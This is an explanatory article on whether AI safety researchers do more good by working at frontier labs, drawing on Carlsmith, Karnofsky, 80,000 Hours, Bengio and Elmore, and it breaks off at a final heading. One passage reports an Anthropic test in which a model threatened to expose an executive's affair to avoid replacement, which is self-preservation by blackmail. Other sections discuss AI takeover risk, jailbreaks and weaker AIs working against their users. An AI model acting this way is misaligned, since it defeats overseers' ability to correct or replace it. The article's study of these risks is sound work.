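# Safety researchers' "influence from inside" rationale for working at racing AI labs

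## What "influence from inside" means and who says it

Samuel Marks leads a research team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In September 2026, Marks wrote on X, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Marks's stated reason for working at Anthropic is the hope that doing safety research there will "reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes".

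The post responded to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, and other researchers spoke up the same week. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning AI much smarter than people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, warned that "most people could die" while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk.

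What joins the fear to the job is the inside rationale: the claim that a worried person does more good by working at a company in the race to build advanced AI than by staying out, because presence there brings influence. The dilemma is older than the 2026 warnings. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, has published guidance on it since 2023. The verdict in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is "it's complicated": some of these jobs may be among the best available for reducing the risk, and others may do serious harm. (The organization has a tie to the industry. A cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.)

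Some people doubt that the fear is real. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that critics suspect the labs of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from newcomers. The reporters responded that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. That is decent evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't settle whether the fear is justified or whether these people should stay at the labs.

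### What frontier labs do

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, engineers train a neural network to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data. More data and computing power generally produce a more capable model. In post-training, they adjust the model so that it follows instructions and is usable as a product. The lab then sells access to the model, and the revenue, along with investors' money, helps pay for the next one.

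Capabilities research aims to make models more powerful, for instance by enlarging them or by finding more efficient designs and training methods. Safety research aims to make them safe, and includes alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Safety research is still immature. As Marks described it, developers cannot program a model's behavior as they could with ordinary software. They can nudge it toward better behavior, but they have no robust method for doing so. Insofar as there is a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their own successors. Researchers who take that plan seriously have a reason to want to work at the labs that have the newest systems.

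Some work is both safety research and capabilities research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Most researchers count it as an alignment technique because it makes models easier to control. But a model that does what people want is also a better product, and 80,000 Hours notes that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field. It guesses that much alignment research still lowers the risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree sharply about which research does, so a safety job title doesn't by itself show that someone's work makes AI safer.

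Most people at a frontier lab have no such title. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles, including engineering, sales, recruitment and fundraising, mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. It distinguishes these from a smaller group of jobs that address the danger directly: safety research, protecting models from theft, and writing the rules under which the company releases a model. The inside rationale is easiest to state for this smaller group, but people in very different jobs use it too.

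### Why people call it a race

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. Marks, who signed the statement, described many staff at AI developers as desperate to slow down.

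Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a problem from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two labs would each prefer that both go slowly rather than both rush, but each does better by rushing whatever the other does. A lab that rushes takes the lead if its rival slows down, while slowing down when the rival rushes gives the lead away and makes nobody safer. Both labs therefore rush and end up with the outcome they like less.

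Some of the signatories seem to have a slightly different game in mind, an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does," in a comment on the statement's website that akrolsmir (2026) copied into *Pacing the Frontier*. A lab in an assurance game would gladly slow down if it could be sure the others would too, and an agreement with good inspections would let it be sure. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would sign the same agreement and then look for ways to cheat. The difference matters to anyone who takes a lab job because they think the race can't be stopped, since a race of the first kind is much easier to stop.

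In the comments, employees outside safety teams also expressed worry. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. All three were employees when they signed.

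The number of people who reason this way is harder to estimate. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed. These figures are a poor measure of the inside rationale. The statement never mentions extinction, so signers need not believe in that risk, and some worried employees may have had reasons not to sign. The website also did not collect people's reasons for staying.

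### Salary and equity

Frontier labs pay employees a salary and equity, which means shares in the company or rights to acquire them. Equity usually vests, meaning that employees earn it in portions by staying. Coxon told Axios that no equity vests in the first six months at Anthropic (*Scoop*, 2026).

The sums became public in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined equity of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) shows the calculation. The prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. At the offer price of $83 a share, that comes to roughly $43.9 million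 per employee.

The average leaves out what option holders must pay to acquire their shares, and it lumps the earliest employees together with people who joined last year. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares closed at $88.30 two days after the listing, and insiders still had billions of shares that they could not yet sell. Even after generous discounts for these factors, many of the people who must judge whether their lab has become too dangerous to work for own a large stake in its success. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the opposite possibility, that wealth would free people to leave.

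### The four claims

Spelled out in full, the inside rationale has four parts:

1. Someone will build this technology whether or not I take part.
2. My presence changes how my employer builds it.
3. That change does more good than my work adds to the danger.
4. I would leave if this stopped being true.

Hardly anyone states all four. Marks's post expresses a version of the second as a hope and implies the third. Marks also reports that something close to the first is a common belief among developers, who think they are racing against less responsible rivals. In the same sentence, Marks names commercial incentives as another reason they carry on, which most statements of this kind do not admit. The post does not mention conditions for leaving.

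The claim that someone will build the technology anyway makes the other claims easier to defend. If advanced AI will arrive at about the same time regardless, one more engineer adds little to the danger, and even a small improvement in safety can outweigh it. If enough people could delay the technology by refusing to work on it, the engineer's share of the harm is larger. The claim has a global form, that no country or company will hold back, and a local form, that another applicant would fill the same job. The local form is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone similar would do the job instead.

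Replaceability is a problem for the rationale because anyone who says "someone else would have done it" about the harm has to explain why the same isn't true of the good. One consistent answer is that capabilities researchers are easy to find and people who care about safety are not. 80,000 Hours gives replaceability little weight in either case, because a lab presumably expects better work from the person it offers a job than from the next candidate, and high pay and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce.

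In the claim about presence, "influence" covers at least two things. A researcher can influence a lab by producing something it uses, such as a better test for dangerous behavior, and may need the lab's models and computing power to do so. An employee can also influence a lab through persuasion, such as by arguing in meetings, objecting to a release or raising moral concerns. 80,000 Hours puts much more trust in the research. It advises readers that the chance to change a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus.

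The third claim depends on weighing the good a person does at a lab against the harm, and people dispute what should be counted. The good is whatever the person makes safer. The harm is the speed their work adds to the race, along with any reassurance the public takes from seeing worried people work there. A job that does more good than harm can still be the wrong one if the same person would have done more good at a government institute or a nonprofit. That alternative has to be counted too, because the inside rationale is that working at a lab is better than staying out.

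Unlike the rest of the argument, the promise to leave is a prediction about one's own future conduct, and nobody can check it when the person signs the contract. The rest depends on it, since a person who would stay whatever happened is no longer acting on the argument. 80,000 Hours tells readers who take these jobs to be ready to quit, and to keep savings and friendships outside the company so that they can. A promise to leave "if things get bad" means little unless the person decides beforehand what would count as bad.

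### The employee's claim and the company's

Anthropic makes a similar-sounding argument. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, the company calls its position "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that place to others. The inside rationale is about what one person should do rather than what a company should do, so either argument could be right without the other.

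A researcher who thinks that Anthropic or OpenAI makes the world more dangerous merely by existing can still consistently take a job there if they believe that the lab will exist anyway and that better tests inside it would help. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning for roles aimed directly at reducing the risk. Conversely, someone can be glad that a careful lab is at the front of the race and still see no reason to join it, because it has plenty of applicants or because their own skills are scarcer in government.

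People often rely on the company's argument to complete their own. A safety researcher whose results would be useful at any lab relies on it least. Engineers who make the models more powerful, recruiters and salespeople rely on it most, because their main contribution is to help the company win. They can claim to reduce the danger only if it matters that this company, and no other, comes out ahead. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. In a parting description of Anthropic, quoted by Calcalist, Coxon said people there "believe no one else will act responsibly" and so feel that they must do it themselves, which makes the company's argument a personal duty.

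### Four ways to read it

Defenders of the inside rationale argue that the labs make the decisions and have the best tools, so it is better for worried people to help make those decisions and use those tools. Opponents argue that people who join the labs speed up the race and make it more respectable while changing too little. A sociologist can read the rationale as an account, a statement people give to explain conduct that others might question, and ask what giving it does for the speaker and the firm. A psychologist can read it as dissonance reduction, a way to ease the discomfort of believing that a technology may kill everyone while helping a company build it.

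The sociologist's reading and the psychologist's can both be true of a person whose argument is also sound, because they concern what the argument does for that person rather than whether it is correct. A safety researcher may make the argument because a friend looked doubtful, feel better afterwards, and still be right. But if pay, colleagues and the wish for a clear conscience would have made the researcher confident whether or not the argument was sound, an outsider learns little from that confidence and has to look at what people in these jobs have actually changed.

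## The case for working inside a frontier lab

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced that he had left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker, and would soon join Anthropic. He had spent much of his almost seven years at Open Philanthropy writing about how advanced AI might seize power and how people might prevent that. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* concedes most of what opponents of lab jobs believe about the danger, but still defends taking such a job.

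### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He writes that Anthropic, his new employer, has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face that fact.

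He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and doing so made him more pessimistic. As he describes it, the plan is to get lucky or to get AI systems to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean people can control superintelligent systems without first making big scientific advances. Otherwise, researchers would have to use weaker AI systems to make those advances very quickly. The weaker systems might be faulty or even work against their users. People would also find their output increasingly hard to check, and nobody could learn by trial and error from a failure that ended civilization.

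Carlsmith doesn't believe that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of developing it. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may develop it anyway, and he notes that people can abuse this justification, for instance if they want to be part of the action. He would prefer a global, enforced agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until researchers understand much better how to do so safely.

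But no such agreement exists, and Carlsmith doesn't think one company would bring it about by quitting. He doesn't accept the common reply that each lab should act as it wants all labs to act, because some developers say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so they would not follow a careful lab that stopped. So someone can want the whole race to end and still not want Anthropic to drop out alone.

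Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, because a frontier lab can do some useful things better than others can, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can run alignment research on the newest models and publish the results, show the world examples of alarming AI behavior, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation or a pause. He weighs these benefits against Anthropic's contribution to the race and to the speed of AI development. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

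That thought experiment is weaker than it looks, as Carlsmith partly admits. Doing it properly means imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing otherwise, and some of them might be doing excellent safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business. He offers no numbers and says he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like.

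He thinks, however, that taking the job could be right even if Anthropic were harmful overall, provided that his own work there did good. He explains in a footnote that this is harder than it sounds because, to a first approximation, new employees should expect to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing. People who join a harmful one should therefore expect to add to the harm, for example by recruiting good staff for a reckless lab.

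Carlsmith argues that the direction of a person's own work can outweigh this. Someone who finds dangerous flaws in a reckless lab's models may reduce the risk even though most colleagues increase it. He says that this argument has to be made case by case, allowing for bias, uncertainty and long-standing rules of thumb. Even if the expected benefits exceed the harms, it may still be wrong to take part in a harmful enterprise. Another consideration is what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way made the same choice.

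Carlsmith leaves these questions open, but he reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic and others at institutions he thinks are worse. An intuition about people one knows and respects is weak evidence, but the distinction between a harmful company and a harmful job doesn't depend on it.

Carlsmith's own job was to help design Claude's constitution, and he raises an awkward objection to this work. Most of the risk of an AI takeover may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and it is harder to make an AI obey "do not take over the world" than to write it. He gives this some weight, but replies that an obedient AI could also do terrible harm if its instructions had unintended consequences, as with King Midas's wish. The constitution's wording may also affect how well training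 works, and it matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He thought his background suited the task, and after years of writing about AI development from a distance, he wanted to see it up close.

On January 21, 2026, about two months after Carlsmith was due to start, Anthropic published the constitution and named him as one of its two lead authors. The company uses it in training and says its content directly shapes Claude's behavior. Few new employees see something they worked on adopted so quickly and completely. It's harder to know how different the document would have been without him, or how much it reduces the risk from a model that doesn't follow it.

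### Karnofsky's three routes

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in early 2025 and defended the decision that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He is married to Anthropic's president and told listeners that he was not exactly a neutral party. He said this was one reason he joined, because nonprofits have the advantage of looking independent, but nobody would have seen him as independent wherever he worked, so he gave up little by joining the company. That reason doesn't apply to most people, and he does not think that everyone who wants to work on AI safety should go to Anthropic.

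Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the prisoner's dilemma "explains almost nothing" about AI, because too many developers either don't believe in the risks or are willing to run them. He expected that if everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies, development would slow only slightly, since the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thought this withdrawal would be bad on balance.

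Some later evidence counts against this picture, including the employees' statement of July 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. The wish to slow down seems more common than Karnofsky supposed. But the people he had in mind included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and developers in China, and a statement by employees is weak evidence of what those people would do.

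Karnofsky argues that if the race will go on regardless, a lab inside it can develop easily adopted safety measures that other labs will copy, try out policies that regulators can later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do.

People in the field use "safety tax" to mean the money, staff and speed that a lab gives up to do safety work. Measures with a low safety tax are appealing because rivals don't have to be conscientious to adopt them. Karnofsky wants researchers to put in a lot of effort at the start so that the finished measure carries very little tax. He cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to jailbreak a model, or trick it into giving help that it should refuse. Anthropic had to work hard to make them function at all, and harder still to make them cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt.

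Karnofsky compares this to the campaign for cage-free eggs that Open Philanthropy funded. Animal advocates had been trying to turn people vegan and hoping for a ban on factory farming. Campaigners got much further by asking grocers and fast-food chains for a pledge that cost them little, and sometimes ten protesters were enough. He acknowledges that this method aims to make the situation better and may never make it good. The analogy is imperfect because the egg campaigners pressured companies from outside. Karnofsky concludes from it that somebody has to work out which easy changes to ask for, and he thinks labs are well placed to do that.

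A lab can test policies for regulators, showing that a rule is workable by following it. In 2023, Karnofsky helped develop responsible scaling policies, which are sets of if-then commitments. For example, if a model becomes able to help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the lab must make that model hard to jailbreak. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's version influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar policies within about a year. In the interview, Karnofsky also described a more general "race to the top", in which a lab with a reputation for responsibility finds it easier to recruit, and its rivals have to become more responsible to compete. He warned against treating any of these policies as an ironclad promise, because a company may later decide that the commitment was unwise.

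Gathering data can help even if no other lab changes its behavior. A lab can observe how its models act in tests and how customers use them, and publish what it learns. In Anthropic's well-known blackmail exercise, for example, a model in a fictional company threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" and so give staff something to describe to policymakers.

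Karnofsky believes that all of this works better for a lab with the most powerful or most popular models. His case for the job therefore depends on the company's case for racing. A lab has to compete hard enough to stay at the front and still have staff and money left for safety. He had once doubted that any company could do both. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic was managing it, but that this "may not last". He explained that many of Anthropic's best people joined to do safety work, and that their talent gives the company some slack to do it. When the interviewer suggested that fiercer competition might use up that slack, Karnofsky called it a very strong possibility.

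### The conditions 80,000 Hours sets

80,000 Hours recommends lab jobs with more conditions than Karnofsky does. Its current review, last substantially revised in August 2024, draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress toward AI that would transform society, with exceptions for work that reduces more risk than it adds.

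One test of whether a job qualifies is whether the work would still be useful at an irresponsible company. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting a powerful model from thieves would pass this test and that working in communications would not. Its job board follows the same policy, and in 2026 it listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security.

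80,000 Hours tells applicants to judge a company's intentions more by its large expenditures and business deals than by its public statements. It also warns that the employees they meet at interviews are a biased sample. Most who praise the company's effect on the world will be honest, but companies tend to hire people who already believe in what they are doing.

The review's requirements for applicants are demanding. A good candidate understands the risks very well, keeps questioning the effect of their own work, follows strict security practices, is ready to quit, and is less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. That final condition may be the hardest to apply, since people who are easily swayed are often the last to notice. Carlsmith planned to meet part of it by managing his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

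Someone who takes a job to reduce risk may end up doing other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other ones, and it advises employees to act if their duties change and the work no longer has the effect they wanted. It is also wary of a tempting variant of the inside rationale, in which someone does slightly harmful work now to gain skills and connections for safety work later. It doesn't rule this out, because almost every plan involves some harm, but it recommends looking hard for another way to gain the same experience.

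### How an employee can have influence

People who say they have influence at a lab may mean that they do research there, write company policy, argue over particular decisions or warn people outside it. Each of these depends on the cooperation of different people, so success in one is poor evidence of success in the others.

The case for doing research inside a lab rests on access. 80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, better information and stronger collaborators among the advantages. Inside researchers can also take a result directly to the team that trains the model, while outside researchers have to hope that somebody at a lab reads their paper, believes it and rebuilds the method on the lab's own systems. Karnofsky suggests, for example, searching the training process for cases where a model was accidentally rewarded for cheating, lying or seeking power, and removing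 them. If the lab publishes a method like this, others can use it, so the research may do some good even if the researcher's own managers ignore it.

People who write company policy decide which dangers the lab tests for, how it protects its models and what it must do before a release. Karnofsky's job at Anthropic was largely of this kind. He advised on revisions to the responsible scaling policy, worked out which threats the company should prepare for and helped set security priorities. In July 2025 he was also hoping to persuade the company to plan for the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power. One good rule can affect every later model, but the company's leaders have to accept it, and they can rewrite it when it becomes expensive.

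Many outsiders imagine that a voice for safety inside a lab argues over particular decisions, such as whether to delay a release. 80,000 Hours thinks employees should choose these arguments carefully and spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. Arguing badly can make caution look unconvincing. Applicants can hardly predict whether they will have a chance to win an argument, because that depends on events and on who is present.

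80,000 Hours' more recent *What should you do next?* is more hopeful. It tells lab employees that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees objected in public and in private to the company's political activities and drew "meaningful clarifications and commitments" from it. 80,000 Hours doesn't describe those commitments, so the example shows that OpenAI responded but not how much it changed. The other examples are two former employees, Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours credits both with what they did after leaving, so they are better evidence that lab experience is useful elsewhere than that people should stay.

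Employees who raise the alarm try to influence the public or the government instead of their managers. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks publicly backed parts of his warning while still working there, and Marks called his thread "very worth reading". Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. People take an insider's warning seriously because the insider has seen the technology and has something to lose by speaking.

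Whether an employee can use this channel depends on the terms of the job. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval for what he wrote about his work there, but could write freely about other topics if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He has since used that freedom to write *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which discusses how to hold back the technology that his employer sells. Such restraint is also part of his answer to people who say that anyone who wants to slow AI down should work outside the labs. He argues that labs can share credible evidence of danger and support regulation, and that even a long pause would be of limited use if nobody used the time to learn how to make AI safe.

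Insiders who are free to speak may still have little effect. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he constantly tells people the situation is terrifying, and that if everyone agreed with him the world would probably pause AI development. "It doesn't seem to have much effect," he said. He said this a year before the warnings of 2026 made headlines, and many insiders speaking at once may have more effect than he did alone. Still, his account is sobering because he has unusually good access to the people who run these companies.

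### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together:

Net risk removed = (1 − r) × a × b − h

Here r is replaceability, the chance that someone similar would have done the same useful work; a is the chance that the lab adopts the person's work or advice; b is how much adoption would reduce the risk of catastrophe; and h is the risk the person adds by being there, for instance by making the lab more competitive.

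The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a researcher develops a test for catching deceptive models. There is a 50 percent chance that another applicant would have developed it (r = 0.5) and a 20 percent chance that the lab will use it (a = 0.2). If the lab uses it, the risk of catastrophe falls by 100 in a million. But the researcher's presence adds 4 in a million to the risk.

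The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10 in a million. Subtracting the harm of 4 in a million leaves a net benefit of 6 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, reducing its probability by 6 in a million saves 48,000 lives in expectation. This helps explain why a careful person might base career decisions on such a small reduction in risk.

Now suppose the lab is less receptive and the chance of adoption is 5 percent (a = 0.05). The benefit falls to 2.5 in a million and the harm is still 4 in a million, for a net result of −1.5 in a million. Taking the job now makes the world slightly more dangerous, even though the researcher is just as talented and has written the same test. With the other numbers fixed, the job breaks even when the chance of adoption is 8 percent.

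In a close case, whether the result is positive or negative can also depend on how one counts the harm. The formula treats h as danger that would not have existed without this person. If the 4 in a million is instead the whole harm done by whoever holds the post, and there is a 50 percent chance that a replacement would have done it anyway, the researcher adds only 2 in a million. The result for the less receptive lab then changes from −1.5 to 0.5. 80,000 Hours would discourage relying on that adjustment, because it thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model and that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself even if someone else would do it.

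The formula also leaves out the good that the researcher could do elsewhere. Carlsmith says much of his own uncertainty is about this, and a better opportunity elsewhere is the most likely reason he would leave.

Adoption has no special place in the formula, since dividing b by four would do as much damage as dividing a by four. But adoption is easier to check, because a lab either uses a test or doesn't, and either delays a release or goes ahead. Nobody can observe how much a safety measure reduces the risk of an event that has never happened, or what the rejected applicant would have done.

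A higher chance of adoption also leaves more room for error in the other guesses. If the lab were certain to use the researcher's test, the job would break even with a risk reduction of only 8 in a million, compared with 160 in a million if the chance of adoption were 5 percent. A good researcher can often do similar work elsewhere and hope that the labs pick it up, but being inside is supposed to make adoption more likely. The case for taking the job therefore depends on whether labs act on what their worried employees produce and recommend, particularly when doing so is expensive or slows them down.

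## The case for staying out

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio (2026) grants that people have real reasons to stay at the labs, above all the information and resources there. He asks them to leave anyway, because safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of shipping the next model. He has an interest in their leaving, since he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wants such people to work there or at places like it.

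Holly Elmore, founder of Pause AI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, concedes much less. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), she tells anyone who took a lab job to influence the company that they are deluded and should quit. In 2016, she had favored putting safety-minded people into OpenAI because AI companies were then small enough for a few recruits to affect their culture. She thinks that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was. She sees no way for one newcomer to influence a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and she expects the company to change the newcomer instead.

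When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, Elmore publicly commented "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her. Carlsmith, Bengio and Elmore all think AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about what a worried person should do about it.

### Safety work that feeds the race

Opponents of lab jobs point out that labs mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful. They argue that safety researchers who refuse to do capabilities research can still advance it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example, but there are others. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems, may require models as good as human researchers before anyone knows how to align them. A test for dangerous abilities also gives engineers a score to improve. Interpretability research may reveal ways to make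 a model more efficient.

Remmelt (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that a report about a dangerous ability can inspire colleagues to build it. Managers can also tell a safety researcher to do product work, and someone who refuses may lose the job.

Carlsmith thinks that parts of the AI safety community have worried too much about accidentally speeding up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. Much of this speedup also depends little on where the researcher works. If an independent institute publishes a better way to control models, every lab can use it to improve its products. The objection therefore also applies to much of the research at the nonprofits that opponents of lab work recommend instead. A lab job adds to the problem mainly by getting results into products faster and by giving one company results it can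 keep private.

A safety measure may also fail because of how the lab responds to it. *Notes on risk compensation* discusses people's tendency to take more risks when they are better protected, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Suppose a lab will accept a 5 percent chance of disaster, and a researcher finds a way to halve the danger of any model. If the lab then builds a more powerful model that brings the chance back to 5 percent, the researcher has made AI more capable without making anyone safer. The post argues that such behavior can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety work, or even leave people in more danger than before.

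The worry that better safety work speeds labs up is hard to reconcile with another common belief among opponents, that labs will press on whatever their safety staff find. A lab already going as fast as it can won't go faster because its safety improves, so the improvement is a pure gain. But if a lab does hold back when its models look dangerous, people who can show that they are dangerous have some influence over it. Both claims can be true only of different labs, or of the same lab at different times.

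### One more researcher

Opponents also argue that one more researcher will barely change the odds of a good outcome. They say no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than people. To steer a lab from inside, a newcomer would have to win an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, push the company to act against its commercial interests, and survive the backlash. Even then, the race might not slow if the most reckless company sets its pace.

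Defenders of lab jobs reply that even a tiny improvement in the odds can matter a great deal. If one person raised the labs' chance of building superintelligence safely from 20 percent to 20.01 percent, with 8 billion lives at stake, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

This is a good reply to the claim that small effects don't matter, but the same arithmetic applies to small harms. Suppose researchers outside the labs are more likely to solve the problem but need more time. A newcomer who speeds up a lab leaves them less time. If that lowers the overall chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point, it cancels the gain.

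One critic of this case against lab jobs complained that its conclusion rests on premises that most people who fear AI don't accept. The critic suggested that opponents of lab jobs put the main premise, that labs will fail at alignment and nonprofits can succeed, in the headline. Someone who thinks a lab has a fair chance of solving alignment has an obvious reason to join it, but someone who thinks it has no chance will see the job as helping a doomed project.

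People who think a lab could succeed expect alignment to resemble ordinary AI training work. Researchers would observe how training affects a model's behavior, adjust the training, and try to predict what will change in the next model. They note that current models behave much better than most people would have expected a decade ago. Opponents answer that these models still flatter users and can be jailbroken, so the methods used to train them offer little protection against a superintelligence. Today's good behavior is some evidence that the methods work, but it comes from systems that people can still test and correct.

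Some opponents also suspect wishful thinking, because believing that alignment is ordinary lab work lets researchers justify a well-paid, prestigious job. One defender had heard the same argument made against theoretical research, which lets researchers justify a pleasant nonprofit job away from the competition, and found it unconvincing in both cases. Even if the suspicion is correct, it has no bearing on which kind of research will work.

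A more practical reply is that outside research does no good unless somebody at a lab can apply it. Opponents of joining labs think ordinary engineers there could follow a good published method without safety researchers' help. That would be plausible if published methods were ready to use, but they rarely are. Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, for instance, needed a lot of work inside the company first.

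### Sounding the alarm

Some people take lab jobs so they can warn the world if they see something terrible coming. Opponents have three doubts about this plan.

First, labs worry about leaks and are likely to restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, especially as the stakes rise. Some people already at the labs say privately that they would blow the whistle, and a new recruit is unlikely to see more than they do.

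Second, an employee can probably blow the whistle only once. Even if the law stops a lab from firing a whistleblower, managers can move that person away from sensitive work. Employees therefore have a reason to save their warning for the most important moment, and they may wait too long.

Third, the signs may be unclear, and there may never be one document or experiment that settles the matter. Opponents think the labs are already taking outrageous risks openly. If the existing evidence hasn't persuaded politicians and the public, an insider can't easily tell what would.

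Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a partial answer to the first doubt. Coxon had been there for only four months, but Axios reported that his post had more than 115 million views within days. His main news was that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone, so he didn't need a secret. A junior employee can report what colleagues believe, but it is less clear that one would learn of a dangerous experiment the company wanted to hide.

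The episode gives opponents more support on the second doubt. Coxon gave up his position inside when he gave his warning, although Hubinger and Marks backed parts of it and kept their jobs. Employees seem able to voice general fears about the industry more than once, but this doesn't show that they could repeatedly expose their own employer's secrets.

In the discussion of Remmelt's post, a commenter argued that nobody had blown the whistle because the models of the time weren't yet dangerous enough, and that the time to act would come when a lab was close to AI that could disempower people. Remmelt wanted a larger safety margin and feared that by then the companies would be too powerful to restrain. Remmelt proposed that insiders expose present-day wrongdoing, such as the use of illegally copied data, which could support lawsuits long before anyone proved a risk of extinction. This avoids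 the problem of unclear signs, since a court can recognize illegal copying more easily than an approaching catastrophe, but it requires an employee who is willing to damage the company now.

A more modest reason to join a lab is to observe it. One participant in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* sees some value even in a ceremonial safety job, because the researcher can follow what a top lab is doing and use the experience later. The same participant thinks isolating capabilities researchers from safety concerns would be bad. Opponents reply that confidentiality rules limit what these researchers can pass on.

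### Lending the lab a good name

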